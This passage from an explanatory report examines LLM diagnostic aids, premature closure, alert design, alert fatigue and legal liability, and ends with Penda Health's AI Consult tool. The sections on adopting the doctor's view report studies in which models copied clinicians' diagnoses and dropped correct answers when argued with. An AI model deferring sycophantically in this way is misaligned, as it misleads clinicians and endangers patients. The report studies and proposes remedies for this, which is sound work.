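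Making the model ask more questions did not fix this. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 continue past the point where it would have stopped, up to 20 questions, it averaged 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions. Most of the diagnoses it added were wrong. The extra questions stayed close to its first idea, so early stopping was only part of the problem. Including two symptoms shared by both conditions in the opening helped more, raising the share of cases in which GPT-5.6 found the second condition from 37% to 51%.

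None of the six models in the benchmark named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of consultations. Early commitment explains only some of these failures. Even when the patient had a single condition, GPT-5.6 gave exactly the right answer in 27% of consultations at best. It often failed by adding conditions the patient didn't have. The cases are also synthetic, and half come from a decision tool for children.

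Models may also fail to make good use of later evidence. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* compared the diagnoses four models made from real patients' first 24 hours of data with those they made from the complete record. None of the models was more accurate with the complete record. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 59.2%, though the drop could be due to chance. The models may have settled on a diagnosis from the early findings, or they may have missed useful findings in the longer record. Either would be a problem for a tool that rereads the woman's chart in the evening.

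Models may also be weakest at generating alternative diagnoses, the task that matters most for reopening a diagnosis. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Rao and colleagues in which LLMs were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the alternatives.

### Adopting the doctor's view

The AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues seemed to copy from the doctors' lists, and *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested for the same behavior on a larger scale. The researchers gave 61 difficult published cases to eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how long the model reasoned before answering. Each model worked first from the case alone, then from the case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

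Models listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 65.8% of simulations when working alone and in 93.5% after reading the clinician's list. On average, their own lists included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list contained it and 5.4 points less often when it did not. That drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

Showing the model the doctor's opinion is less useful than those averages suggest. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain comes from copying, and a doctor who already has the right diagnosis on the list learns nothing when the AI repeats it. The 5.4-point loss affects doctors who have missed the diagnosis and could have learned it from the AI.

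The researchers also had a simulated clinician argue with the model after it chose a diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

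GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost any argument, so its agreement was not evidence that the clinician was right. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 rarely gave up a right answer, but it also kept most of its wrong ones. For a tool meant to prevent premature closure, changing answers too rarely is probably a lesser fault than changing them too easily. If the woman's doctor tells such a model that her legs are always swollen, it will probably keep the clot on its list. If the model instead sticks to heart failure, a doctor who suspects a clot can still order the scan.

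How the clinician argued also mattered, but the effect differed between models. GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 46% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one and in 17% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning a correct diagnosis in 43% of cases with reasons and 74% without. A hospital therefore can't teach its doctors one way of disagreeing that is safe with every AI model.

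### Hiding the diagnosis, or running the model twice

The simplest remedy for sycophancy is to withhold the doctor's diagnosis until the model has answered. The simulations support this for the more compliant models. The closest test with clinicians is the trial by Everett and colleagues. It can't isolate the effect of hiding the diagnosis, because the physicians whose opinions the model had not seen also read its list earlier than the other physicians did.

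Hiding the doctor's assessment from the model can remove real information. The doctor may have written "heart failure, same as her last three admissions" after recognizing a pattern that appears nowhere else in the record.

Running the model twice would keep that information. In the blind pass, the software sends the model only the woman's history, measurements and test results, and saves the resulting list of diagnoses. In the informed pass, it adds the doctor's assessment, runs the model again and compares the two lists. If pulmonary embolism appears only in the blind list, the doctor's opinion may have led the model to drop it, and the software should show it with the findings that supported it. If a diagnosis appears only in the informed list, the software should check whether the model cites a new fact for it or just repeats the doctor.

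A single pair of runs is not enough, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose embolism appears in 60% of runs whatever the doctor thinks. By chance, it would then appear in the blind list and be missing from the informed one in 24% of pairs (0.6 × 0.4). Several runs of each kind would show whether the doctor's opinion changed how often embolism appears. The simulations did essentially this, with 20 runs per case, but only to measure the models' behavior, and no clinician has used the comparison to make a diagnosis.

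A simpler option keeps the doctor's opinion but labels it as doubtful. The researchers added a statement to the clinician's message that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". Without the statement, a misleading list reduced the share of GPT-5's answers that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding it eliminated that loss and preserved the benefit of a good list. The woman's doctor feels no doubt and would never type such a statement, but software could add it automatically. This too has been tested only on models, and it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous of the clinician's suggested next steps.

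### Asking for the test that would change the answer

Another remedy is to ask the model which test would best separate the leading diagnoses. Suppose the chance of a clot is 10%. A high level of the heart strain hormone would leave it close to 10%, because high levels are common with or without a clot. If a CT scan is positive in 90% of patients with a clot and 5% of those without, a positive scan raises the chance to 67% and a negative one lowers it to about 1%.

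Models don't reliably choose such tests. Kesmen and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree, a simple program that always asked the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. GPT-5.6 asked more questions but got less information from each. It was still less accurate than the tree when given the tree's evidence, so it also had trouble using good evidence.

The method also depends on the model's list of diagnoses. If the list includes only heart failure and pneumonia, the most informative test is the one that separates those two, and it may reveal nothing about a clot.

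### Giving one agent the job of disagreeing

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one LLM plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist checks the panel's work for consistency. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

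The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences, and a separate model with the full case file revealed a finding only if someone asked for it. This tests premature closure better than an ordinary vignette, which would mention a swollen calf whether or not the reader thought to check for one.

With OpenAI's o3, the five-doctor panel diagnosed 81.9% of cases correctly, compared with 78.6% for o3 alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Accuracy improved more with weaker models, and the average improvement across models was 11 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favors the panel because the researchers had refined it with physicians' help, while the models working alone had only a minimal prompt.

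Nori and colleagues also read cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. They report that o3 seemed to anchor on first impressions, while the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any test, and the patient admitted drinking it. However, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison, not Dr. Challenger. The researchers did not report results for a panel without Dr. Challenger, so it is unclear how much that role contributed.

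Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system solved 83% of the complex cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference works and 22% for those who could not. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The Chinese column 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient from the paper with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5, working alone, pursued a nerve disorder. The panel linked the bleeding gums to earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, tested the patient's vitamin C level and found scurvy.

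Much of the improvement seems to come from better underlying models. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the study's data support this and that the panel added a further gain. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French report, says the panel's benefit was limited in emergency cases, the kind most like the woman's.

These studies compared the system with physicians working without it, so they don't show whether a doctor who read Dr. Challenger's objections would change a diagnosis. The 2025 benchmark also contained no healthy patients, so it can't show how often the panel would raise a false alarm. Since one model plays all five doctors, they share the same gaps in knowledge. If the model hasn't learned that heart failure usually swells both legs, none of them, including Dr. Challenger, can raise that point.

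### Why agreement can mean so little

Even a model that never sees the doctor's diagnosis may read the same misleading note. Suppose the woman's doctor puts the chance of a clot at 10% and the AI answers "heart failure alone". When the AI works from the findings, suppose it gives that answer for 90% of patients without a clot and 30% of patients with one. The answer is then three times as likely for a patient without a clot, so the chance that she has one falls to about 3.6%.

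If the AI just follows the triage note, it gives the same answer for every patient whose note says "heart failure", whether or not they have a clot, so the chance of a clot stays at 10%. If it follows the note half the time and works from the findings the other half, the chance falls only to about 7%. A doctor who orders scans when the chance is at least 5% should order one in both cases, and skip it only if the AI worked entirely from the findings. But the screen shows the same words each time, so the doctor can't tell how the AI reached its answer.

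Asking more models doesn't solve this if they all read the same record. In the simulations with 61 cases, keeping only the next steps that a model suggested in more than half of its 20 runs removed most of the harmful ones it had copied from the clinician. This worked because many of the copied suggestions did not appear consistently across runs. A note that misleads the model every time will produce the same error in all 20 runs, and the agreement will make that error look certain.

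A hospital record can also make one opinion look like several. For example, a nurse writes "heart failure", the doctor copies it into the admission note, and the night team copies it into the handover. A model or a tired doctor reading all three may treat them as separate evidence.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the second opinion rests on new observations. EconoTimes reports that in a study Microsoft plans at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, patients will interact with the system directly and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The AI would take its own history and could ask the woman whether one leg hurts. But she might still begin by telling both the AI and the physician that it's her heart failure again, which could steer them toward the same diagnosis.

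## When to interrupt: false alarms, alert fatigue and the cost of dissent

An AI that usually agrees with the doctor is most useful when it has grounds to disagree. For the woman with heart failure, it would alert the doctor to a possible clot. But any rule that triggers the alert for her will also trigger it for other breathless patients, most of whom won't have a clot.

### How many alerts would be right

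The positive predictive value of an alert depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a clot who trigger the alert. Specificity is the share of patients without a clot who don't trigger it. Prevalence is how common clots are among the patients the software checks. True alerts come from the first group of patients and false alerts from the second, so:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

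In 1,000 visits like those in the VA study, where doctors diagnosed a clot within 30 days in 1.1%, 11 patients would have a clot. An alert with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would go off for about 10 of them and for about 99 of the 989 patients without a clot, so about 9% of the 109 alerts would be correct.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
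| 90% | 90% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 11 | 99 | 10% |
| 90% | 95% | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% barely changes the share of alerts that are correct, while raising specificity by the same amount makes half of them correct. Nearly all emergency department patients have no clot, so a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts.

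At the same sensitivity and specificity, a much larger share of alerts is correct when the condition is common. AuntMinnie's *AI-driven triage alerts in the ED deemed 'effective safety net'* reports on software that checked 682 head CT scans for bleeding. It flagged 133 scans, 46 of them wrongly, and missed 11 bleeds. Its sensitivity was 89% and its specificity 92%, close to those of the imaginary clot alert, but 65% of its alerts were correct because about one scan in seven showed a bleed. Across three conditions, the radiologists received 1.5 false alerts a day, and the software caught a life-threatening finding they had missed about once every five days. The researchers considered that rate acceptable.

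### Alerting only when nobody has checked

An alert about a clot is wasted if the doctor has already ordered the scan. The software could therefore alert the doctor only if the record contains neither a test for a clot nor a stated reason for ruling one out.

The VA data allow a rough estimate of this restriction's effect. Per 1,000 visits, doctors tested 132 patients and found about 2 clots in the emergency department, which leaves about 9 undiscovered clots among the 868 untested patients. (This assumes that the tests missed nothing and that every clot found within 30 days was present at the visit.) The restricted alert would go off for about 8 of those 9 patients and for 86 without a clot, so about 8% of its alerts would be correct. That is slightly lower than without the restriction, because clots are a little rarer among patients whom doctors chose not to test. But all 8 correct alerts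 would be for clots that the doctor missed, so the share of alerts that identify a missed clot would rise from 7% (8 of 109) to about 8%.

The improvement is small because the VA doctors tested so few patients. In a department that tested half of such patients, the restriction would remove about half the alerts. The restriction also works only if the software gives doctors time to order a test before it alerts them. In the study by Ly and colleagues, doctors who tested for a clot did so 76 minutes after arrival on average, so an alert at triage would interrupt many who were going to order a test anyway.

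### Why 9% can be enough

An alert that is wrong ten times out of eleven can still be worth acting on, depending on what the doctor has to do in response. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, the protocol for a randomized trial, cites a calculation that testing does more harm than good when the chance of a clot is below 1.8%. Below that threshold, even a D-dimer blood test is a mistake, because a high result commits the doctor to a CT scan that will probably hurt more patients than it helps.

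The average VA patient has a 1.1% chance of a clot, which is below the threshold for testing. A patient who triggers the alert has a 9% chance, five times the threshold, and one who doesn't has about a 0.1% chance. The alert therefore separates patients who should be tested from those who shouldn't, even though most of its warnings are false.

The 109 patients may not all need a CT scan. A clinician could first compare the patient's calves, which takes a minute and harms nobody, and then order a D-dimer. The alert "About 1 in 11 patients like this has a clot; no leg examination on record" would be true for every patient whose legs nobody had checked, whereas "Pulmonary embolism likely" would be false for most of the 109.

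Clinicians seem to accept false alarms when the stakes are high. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One said that false positives were tolerable "for things that are more serious", and another was happy with a prominent alert that required a response if the safety risk was high. But a third often disagreed with the hospital's sepsis warning and couldn't remember ever catching a new case because of it. Sepsis is serious, so high stakes alone don't keep clinicians interested in an alert.

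### From an alert to a corrected diagnosis

For an alert to correct a missed diagnosis, three things have to happen in turn:

chance an error is corrected = chance it triggers an alert × chance the doctor reads the alert × chance the doctor acts on it well

If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the alert corrects only about half of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The net benefit to patients is smaller still, because false alerts also lead doctors to abandon some correct diagnoses and cause harm through extra tests.

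A more sensitive alert flags more of the patients who have the condition, but doctors may read a smaller share of its alerts. Suppose 10,000 breathless patients haven't been tested for a clot, and 100 of them have a clot. A hospital can choose between a selective alert (70% sensitivity, 97% specificity) and a sensitive one (90% sensitivity, 85% specificity). Suppose also that doctors read 60% of the selective alerts but only 25% of the sensitive ones, because there are so many, and that half of those who read an alert order a scan.

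| | Selective alert | Sensitive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Clots that trigger an alert | 70 | 90 |
| False alerts | 297 | 1,485 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 19% | 6% |
| Share of alerts that doctors read | 60% | 25% |
| Clots found because of the alert | 21 | 11 |
| Scans of patients without a clot | 89 | 186 |

The sensitive alert detects 20 more clots than the selective alert, but doctors using it find about half as many clots and scan twice as many people unnecessarily. They would have to read 47% of the sensitive alerts to find as many clots as they do with the selective alert.

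The unnecessary scans would also reveal incidental findings, such as lung nodules. *Application of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC rule) and age-adjusted D-Dimer* cites a rate of 24% for these. At that rate, the selective alert would lead to about 21 incidental findings and the sensitive one to about 45. If one in every 100 false alerts that doctors read also led them to stop treating real heart failure, the selective alert would harm about two more patients and the sensitive one about four more.

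The reading rates in this example are invented. Real rates are probably lowest for the alerts that matter most, because a doctor who is sure the patient has heart failure is more likely than others both to have missed the clot and to dismiss the alert. A hospital that measures how often doctors read alerts overall will therefore overestimate how often they read the ones that could correct an error.

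### How often clinicians override alerts

Most of the evidence on clinicians overriding alerts comes from drug warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. On average, clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%, so the average override rate is a poor indicator of safety. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes.

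Hechtman and colleagues studied pop-up alerts that let a doctor place an order on the spot. They counted 151,257 alerts of 50 types during 11,278 admissions to seven intensive care units at the University of Michigan, or about 13 per admission. Doctors placed the order in response to 8.2% of the alerts. The most common alerts included recommendations to put up a handwashing sign and to use a standard set of orders for pain medication.

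A clot alert would be rare by comparison. Hospitals in the VA study averaged about 130 eligible visits a year, so the alert with 90% sensitivity and specificity would go off about 14 times a year at each hospital and be right about once. An individual doctor might see it once a year or less. It would add almost nothing to the number of interruptions, but it would arrive among thousands of other alerts, and few doctors would see it often enough to learn that it deserved more attention than a reminder about handwashing. Every team that wants to add an alert can also argue that its own will add few interruptions, which is probably how a hospital ends up with 50 types.

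### Is it fatigue?

High override rates don't prove that clinicians have alert fatigue. Suppose every doctor who saw the clot alert compared the patient's calves, checked a D-dimer and correctly dismissed the alert for everyone without a clot. The override rate would be 91%, even though the alert had worked as intended.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for definitions of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review included a way to measure it, using the number of alerts as a proxy, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is a likely explanation when clinicians override every type of alert at similarly high rates. If clinicians mostly misjudge one type, the problem may be the design of that alert, and triggering it less often could leave dangerous cases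 without a warning. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

Some alerts malfunction, and clinicians may override these even without alert fatigue. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It goes off by mistake if the doctor opens the medication list before the pharmacist has finished with it. Another prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because of an old diagnosis of depression, regardless of why the patient is in hospital.

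Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may be overloaded by too much work and too many uninformative alerts, or they may become desensitized by seeing the same alert repeatedly. A hospital could reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts of any kind, and reduce desensitization by showing a particular alert less often.

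The evidence for desensitization is fairly consistent. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) spent 36 weeks tracking doctors' responses to an alert that encouraged them to recruit patients for a study. The response rate declined steadily as exposure increased. In the Michigan units, the chance that a doctor would place an order was 9.1% the first time an alert appeared and fell slightly, by 0.5%, with each repeat.

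But an alert usually appears again because the doctor didn't act on it the first time, perhaps for a good reason that still holds, so some of the decline at Michigan may reflect sound judgment. The type of alert also mattered far more than repetition. The odds of an order were 67 times higher for an alert about blood transfusion than for the alert the researchers used as the baseline.

The timing of an alert also matters. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for some other purpose. One said they would welcome a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. That would be a natural moment to ask the woman's doctor about a clot, because the doctor would be looking at her results and deciding what to do next.

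None of these studies measured how much clinicians' attention to alerts drops when a smaller share of them is correct, and the selective and sensitive alerts both depend on that relationship. Most of the studies also concern drugs and routine orders. An alert that questions a diagnosis might get more attention because it's unusual, or less because the doctor feels sure. The next section covers an LLM-based alert system in Kenya that is a closer match.

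### When doctors overrule software about clots

Some hospitals already use software that gives advice about pulmonary embolism, but it usually recommends against a scan. *Adherence to clinical decision support ups odds of acute PE ID* (Medical Xpress, 2017) describes a study of 2,993 CT scans for clots. The software used the Wells score, which adds up points for risk factors such as a fast heart rate or an earlier clot. Patients with a score of 4 or less were supposed to have a D-dimer test first and a scan only if the result was high. Doctors overrode this advice for 589 scans.

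Those scans found a clot in 4.2% of cases (about 25 of 589 patients), compared with 11.2% when doctors followed the advice. The software was evidently better than the doctors at predicting which scans would find a clot. The doctors' overrides weren't absurd, since some of these patients did have clots, but they may have gained little because a D-dimer would probably have led to a scan for most of those with clots anyway.

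The difference was smaller in newer data from Mass General Brigham. According to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism*, 18.3% of scans found a clot when doctors followed the software's advice, compared with 14.2% when they overrode it. The number of scans fell by 7.4% after the hospitals introduced the software. The researchers doubt that software alone can do much more to improve how doctors order expensive scans.

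A hospital that added an AI alert for missed clots would have one program discouraging scans and another encouraging them, sometimes for the same patient. The two are compatible if the new alert recommends an examination and a D-dimer test, but if it recommends a scan, the doctor will have to override one of them.

### Hard stops and required reasons

A hard stop is a forcing function that blocks an order altogether. The best-known trial, conducted in 2006 and 2007 at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia, randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a nearly complete block or to standard practice. The block appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of alerts in the blocked group and 14% in the standard-practice group.

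This was a huge effect for an alert, but the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. There were 194 alerts, so about one in 50 led to such a delay. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, cites these delays as a warning to designers. The researchers counted orders rather than cases of bleeding, so nobody knows how many patients the block protected.

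Hard stops work better when a delay is harmless. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a system by Procop and colleagues that blocked doctors from repeating any of more than 1,200 tests too soon unless they telephoned the laboratory. Doctors called about only 3% of the blocked orders, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone.

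For the woman with heart failure, the software could let the diuretic order through and require a response only before the doctor completes the admission. Even then, a patient who needs an intensive care bed shouldn't wait for a form, so the doctor would need a way to skip it.

Requiring a reason is milder, because the doctor can go ahead after typing or selecting one. But O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed found that common reasons, such as "Will monitor", revealed little about why clinicians had overridden the alert. The woman's doctor might enter "known heart failure", the assumption the alert was meant to make the doctor question. Requiring a finding instead would make it harder to respond without thinking. The software could ask whether her calves are the same size and offer "yes", "no" and "not examined", though no trial above has tested such a question.

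### Passive flags

A passive flag, such as an icon beside the patient's name or a score on a dashboard, does not interrupt anyone. Doctors can look at it when they choose.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared a passive icon with a pop-up in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. When the risk was 2% or more, the software randomly showed the clinician either the icon alone or the icon with a pop-up. Of 7,732 visits, 596 (8%) met this threshold, a rate similar to that of the imaginary clot alert.

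Clinicians chose to assess the patient's risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the icon. Only about half of the clinicians who chose to do an assessment after a pop-up documented one, so documented assessments occurred in 22% of pop-up visits and 4% of icon visits. The documented rate in similar patients the year before was 8%, so the icon probably did not increase assessments.

The trial is good evidence that clinicians respond to interruptive alerts, at least in the first six months and when they helped design the alert. It can't show whether their response helped patients, because no patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thinking in the 30 days after the visit.

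An accurate score can also fail to change treatment. In the MARS-ED trial in the Netherlands, emergency doctors saw a machine-learning estimate of their patient's prognosis after making an initial assessment and plan. ReachMD reports that the score ranked a sicker patient above a less sick one about 84% of the time but changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients. The score predicted how ill a patient was likely to become but did not identify what the doctors might have missed, so there may have been nothing for them to change. The result is still discouraging for anyone planning to show the woman's doctor a risk score after the plan is made.

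### Review after the visit

Software can also look for missed diagnoses after the patient has left. It uses rules to search records for warning signs, such as a patient who returns and needs admission within 72 hours, and sends the matching records to a reviewer. *Rules-Based Electronic Triggers Effectively ID Missed Opportunities in Diagnosis* (Solomon, 2024) reports on a set of these rules that researchers applied to emergency visits at 1,321 VA sites. *Screening for Emergency Department Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple rules like the 72-hour one produce many false alarms, and tests whether an LLM could sort the records more efficiently.

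A false alarm does much less damage in a review weeks later. It takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and it doesn't interrupt a busy doctor or lead to a scan. But the review comes too late to help the woman. Its main use is to show a hospital which diagnoses it misses, and therefore which alerts would be worth having.

A faster version might help her. Someone other than her doctor could review the day's alerts each evening and call the ward about the few that looked convincing. The reviewer wouldn't have already settled on heart failure, and the ward would hear from a colleague instead of getting another pop-up. But the hospital would have to pay for the reviewer, and a patient with a clot could die before the evening review.

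### Whether patients do better

Getting doctors to respond to an alert is only an intermediate goal. Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have had more testing than most. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Doctors who received alerts called in kidney specialists and used dialysis more often. Kidney injury got worse in fewer patients, but the death rate didn't fall.

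Individual trials have been more worrying. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* cites a 2021 trial in which patients at nonteaching hospitals died more often with alerts than with usual care. The alerts may have led to treatment some patients didn't need, or the difference may be due to chance, since these hospitals were one subgroup of a larger trial.

Alerts can succeed, though. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, an AI read patients' ECGs and warned their physicians about those at high risk of dying. The trial met its primary outcome, which suggests that an AI warning can improve care without naming a diagnosis, perhaps because physicians watch the flagged patients more closely.

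### What jurors make of a dismissed alert

Doctors who ignore too many alerts may miss a clot, but they also have a legal reason to act on too many. Once an AI has suggested a clot, the warning is in the record. If the doctor dismisses it and the patient dies of a clot, the family's lawyer will probably find the warning.

Bernstein and colleagues tested how much this might matter in an experiment published in *NEJM AI*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality in a patient who died. The researchers varied whether the case mentioned an AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate.

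| What the AI found in the brain bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI detected the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) identifies the second case as lung cancer. When the AI had detected the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient. The radiologist had made the same mistake each time, but participants judged it more harshly if the AI had been right.

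The middle row of the table matters for premature closure because it shows that a radiologist who agreed with a wrong AI fared no worse with jurors than one who had no AI, and perhaps slightly better. Jurors may therefore be most willing to forgive a doctor's error when an AI has falsely confirmed it.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants knew how often the AI's normal results were wrong. Bettelheim likewise reports that fewer participants ruled against the physician when given the AI's error rates. If a jury learned that 91% of the clot alert's warnings are false, it might well decide that dismissing one was reasonable.

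How a doctor responds to the AI also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered the same missed bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had read the scan only once, with the AI's warning already on it, compared with 53% if they had read it both before and after the warning. This gives hospitals a legal argument for clinician-first workflows, whatever their effect on accuracy. But the radiologist who read the scan before the warning also read it twice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading first from that of the extra reading.

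Mock jurors are an imperfect guide to real lawsuits because they read only a short description, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. Bettelheim notes that there are also few precedents involving AI. But the fear of being sued may be enough to change how doctors practice, even if they never lose in court.

### How a prompt to think becomes a reason to scan

Suppose the clot alert appears for a patient whose calves are the same size and whose D-dimer is normal. The doctor has done everything the alert was meant to encourage and has good reason to stop investigating. But if a clot turns up later, the record will show that the doctor overruled an AI that was right. Nobody will sue the doctor for ordering a scan that comes back negative, but the patient bears the scan's risks.

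Baird, a coauthor of both mock-jury experiments, describes the same incentive in radiology: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients then endure follow-up tests, and everyone pays for them. Emergency doctors were under this pressure before AI. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism*, a review, says that doctors test many patients they are convinced have no clot, especially in the United States because of "medicolegal pressure". Kline and colleagues developed the PERC rule, a set of eight criteria, to let doctors rule out a clot in low-risk patients without any test. It can't rule out a clot in patients like the woman, because one criterion is being under 50.

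If doctors scanned everyone who triggered the alert, they would scan 109 of every 1,000 patients and find about 10 clots. At the 24% rate cited earlier, about 24 of the other 99 would have an incidental finding. Doctors would no longer be reconsidering the diagnosis, and their threshold for a scan would depend more on fear of a lawsuit than on the chance of a clot. The alert would still look successful on paper, because doctors would be reading it and acting on it nearly every time.

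Legal pressure may also push developers toward sensitive alerts. A family may blame the developer if its software misses a clot, but responsibility passes to the doctor if the software warns about every patient. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

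Designers can reduce the pressure without waiting for new laws. The alert could display its error rate, so that the record includes the figure alongside the warning. It could also offer "examined, clot unlikely" as a complete response, equal to ordering a scan, with space for the two or three findings that support it. The doctor would then have written evidence of a second look, though a hurried doctor could still fill in the boxes without taking one.

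## What happened in working clinics

Since early 2025, clinicians in Nairobi, Kenya, have used an LLM that checks their notes during a visit and interrupts when it finds a serious problem. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics, built the tool, AI Consult, into its electronic record. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised internship year and often has no specialist to ask. Researchers have studied AI Consult in nearly 40,000 visits and then in a randomized trial. In both studies, clinicians used it with real patients, and researchers planted no errors.

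### A check that runs when the clinician moves on

The first version of Penda's AI tool, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The second version runs automatically when the clinician types in and then leaves one of five fields in the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medications. The software then sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The instructions to the model include Kenyan guidelines, details of what Penda's clinics can offer, and examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action.

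Green appears as a check mark and needs no action. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. This makes red a forcing function, but it requires only acknowledgment, so the clinician can close the pop-up and keep the diagnosis.

The first checks run before the clinician has entered a diagnosis, so the model can't repeat one unless the main complaint already includes it, as the triage note did for the woman with heart failure. The later checks include the clinician's diagnosis.

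### Problems that appeared in use

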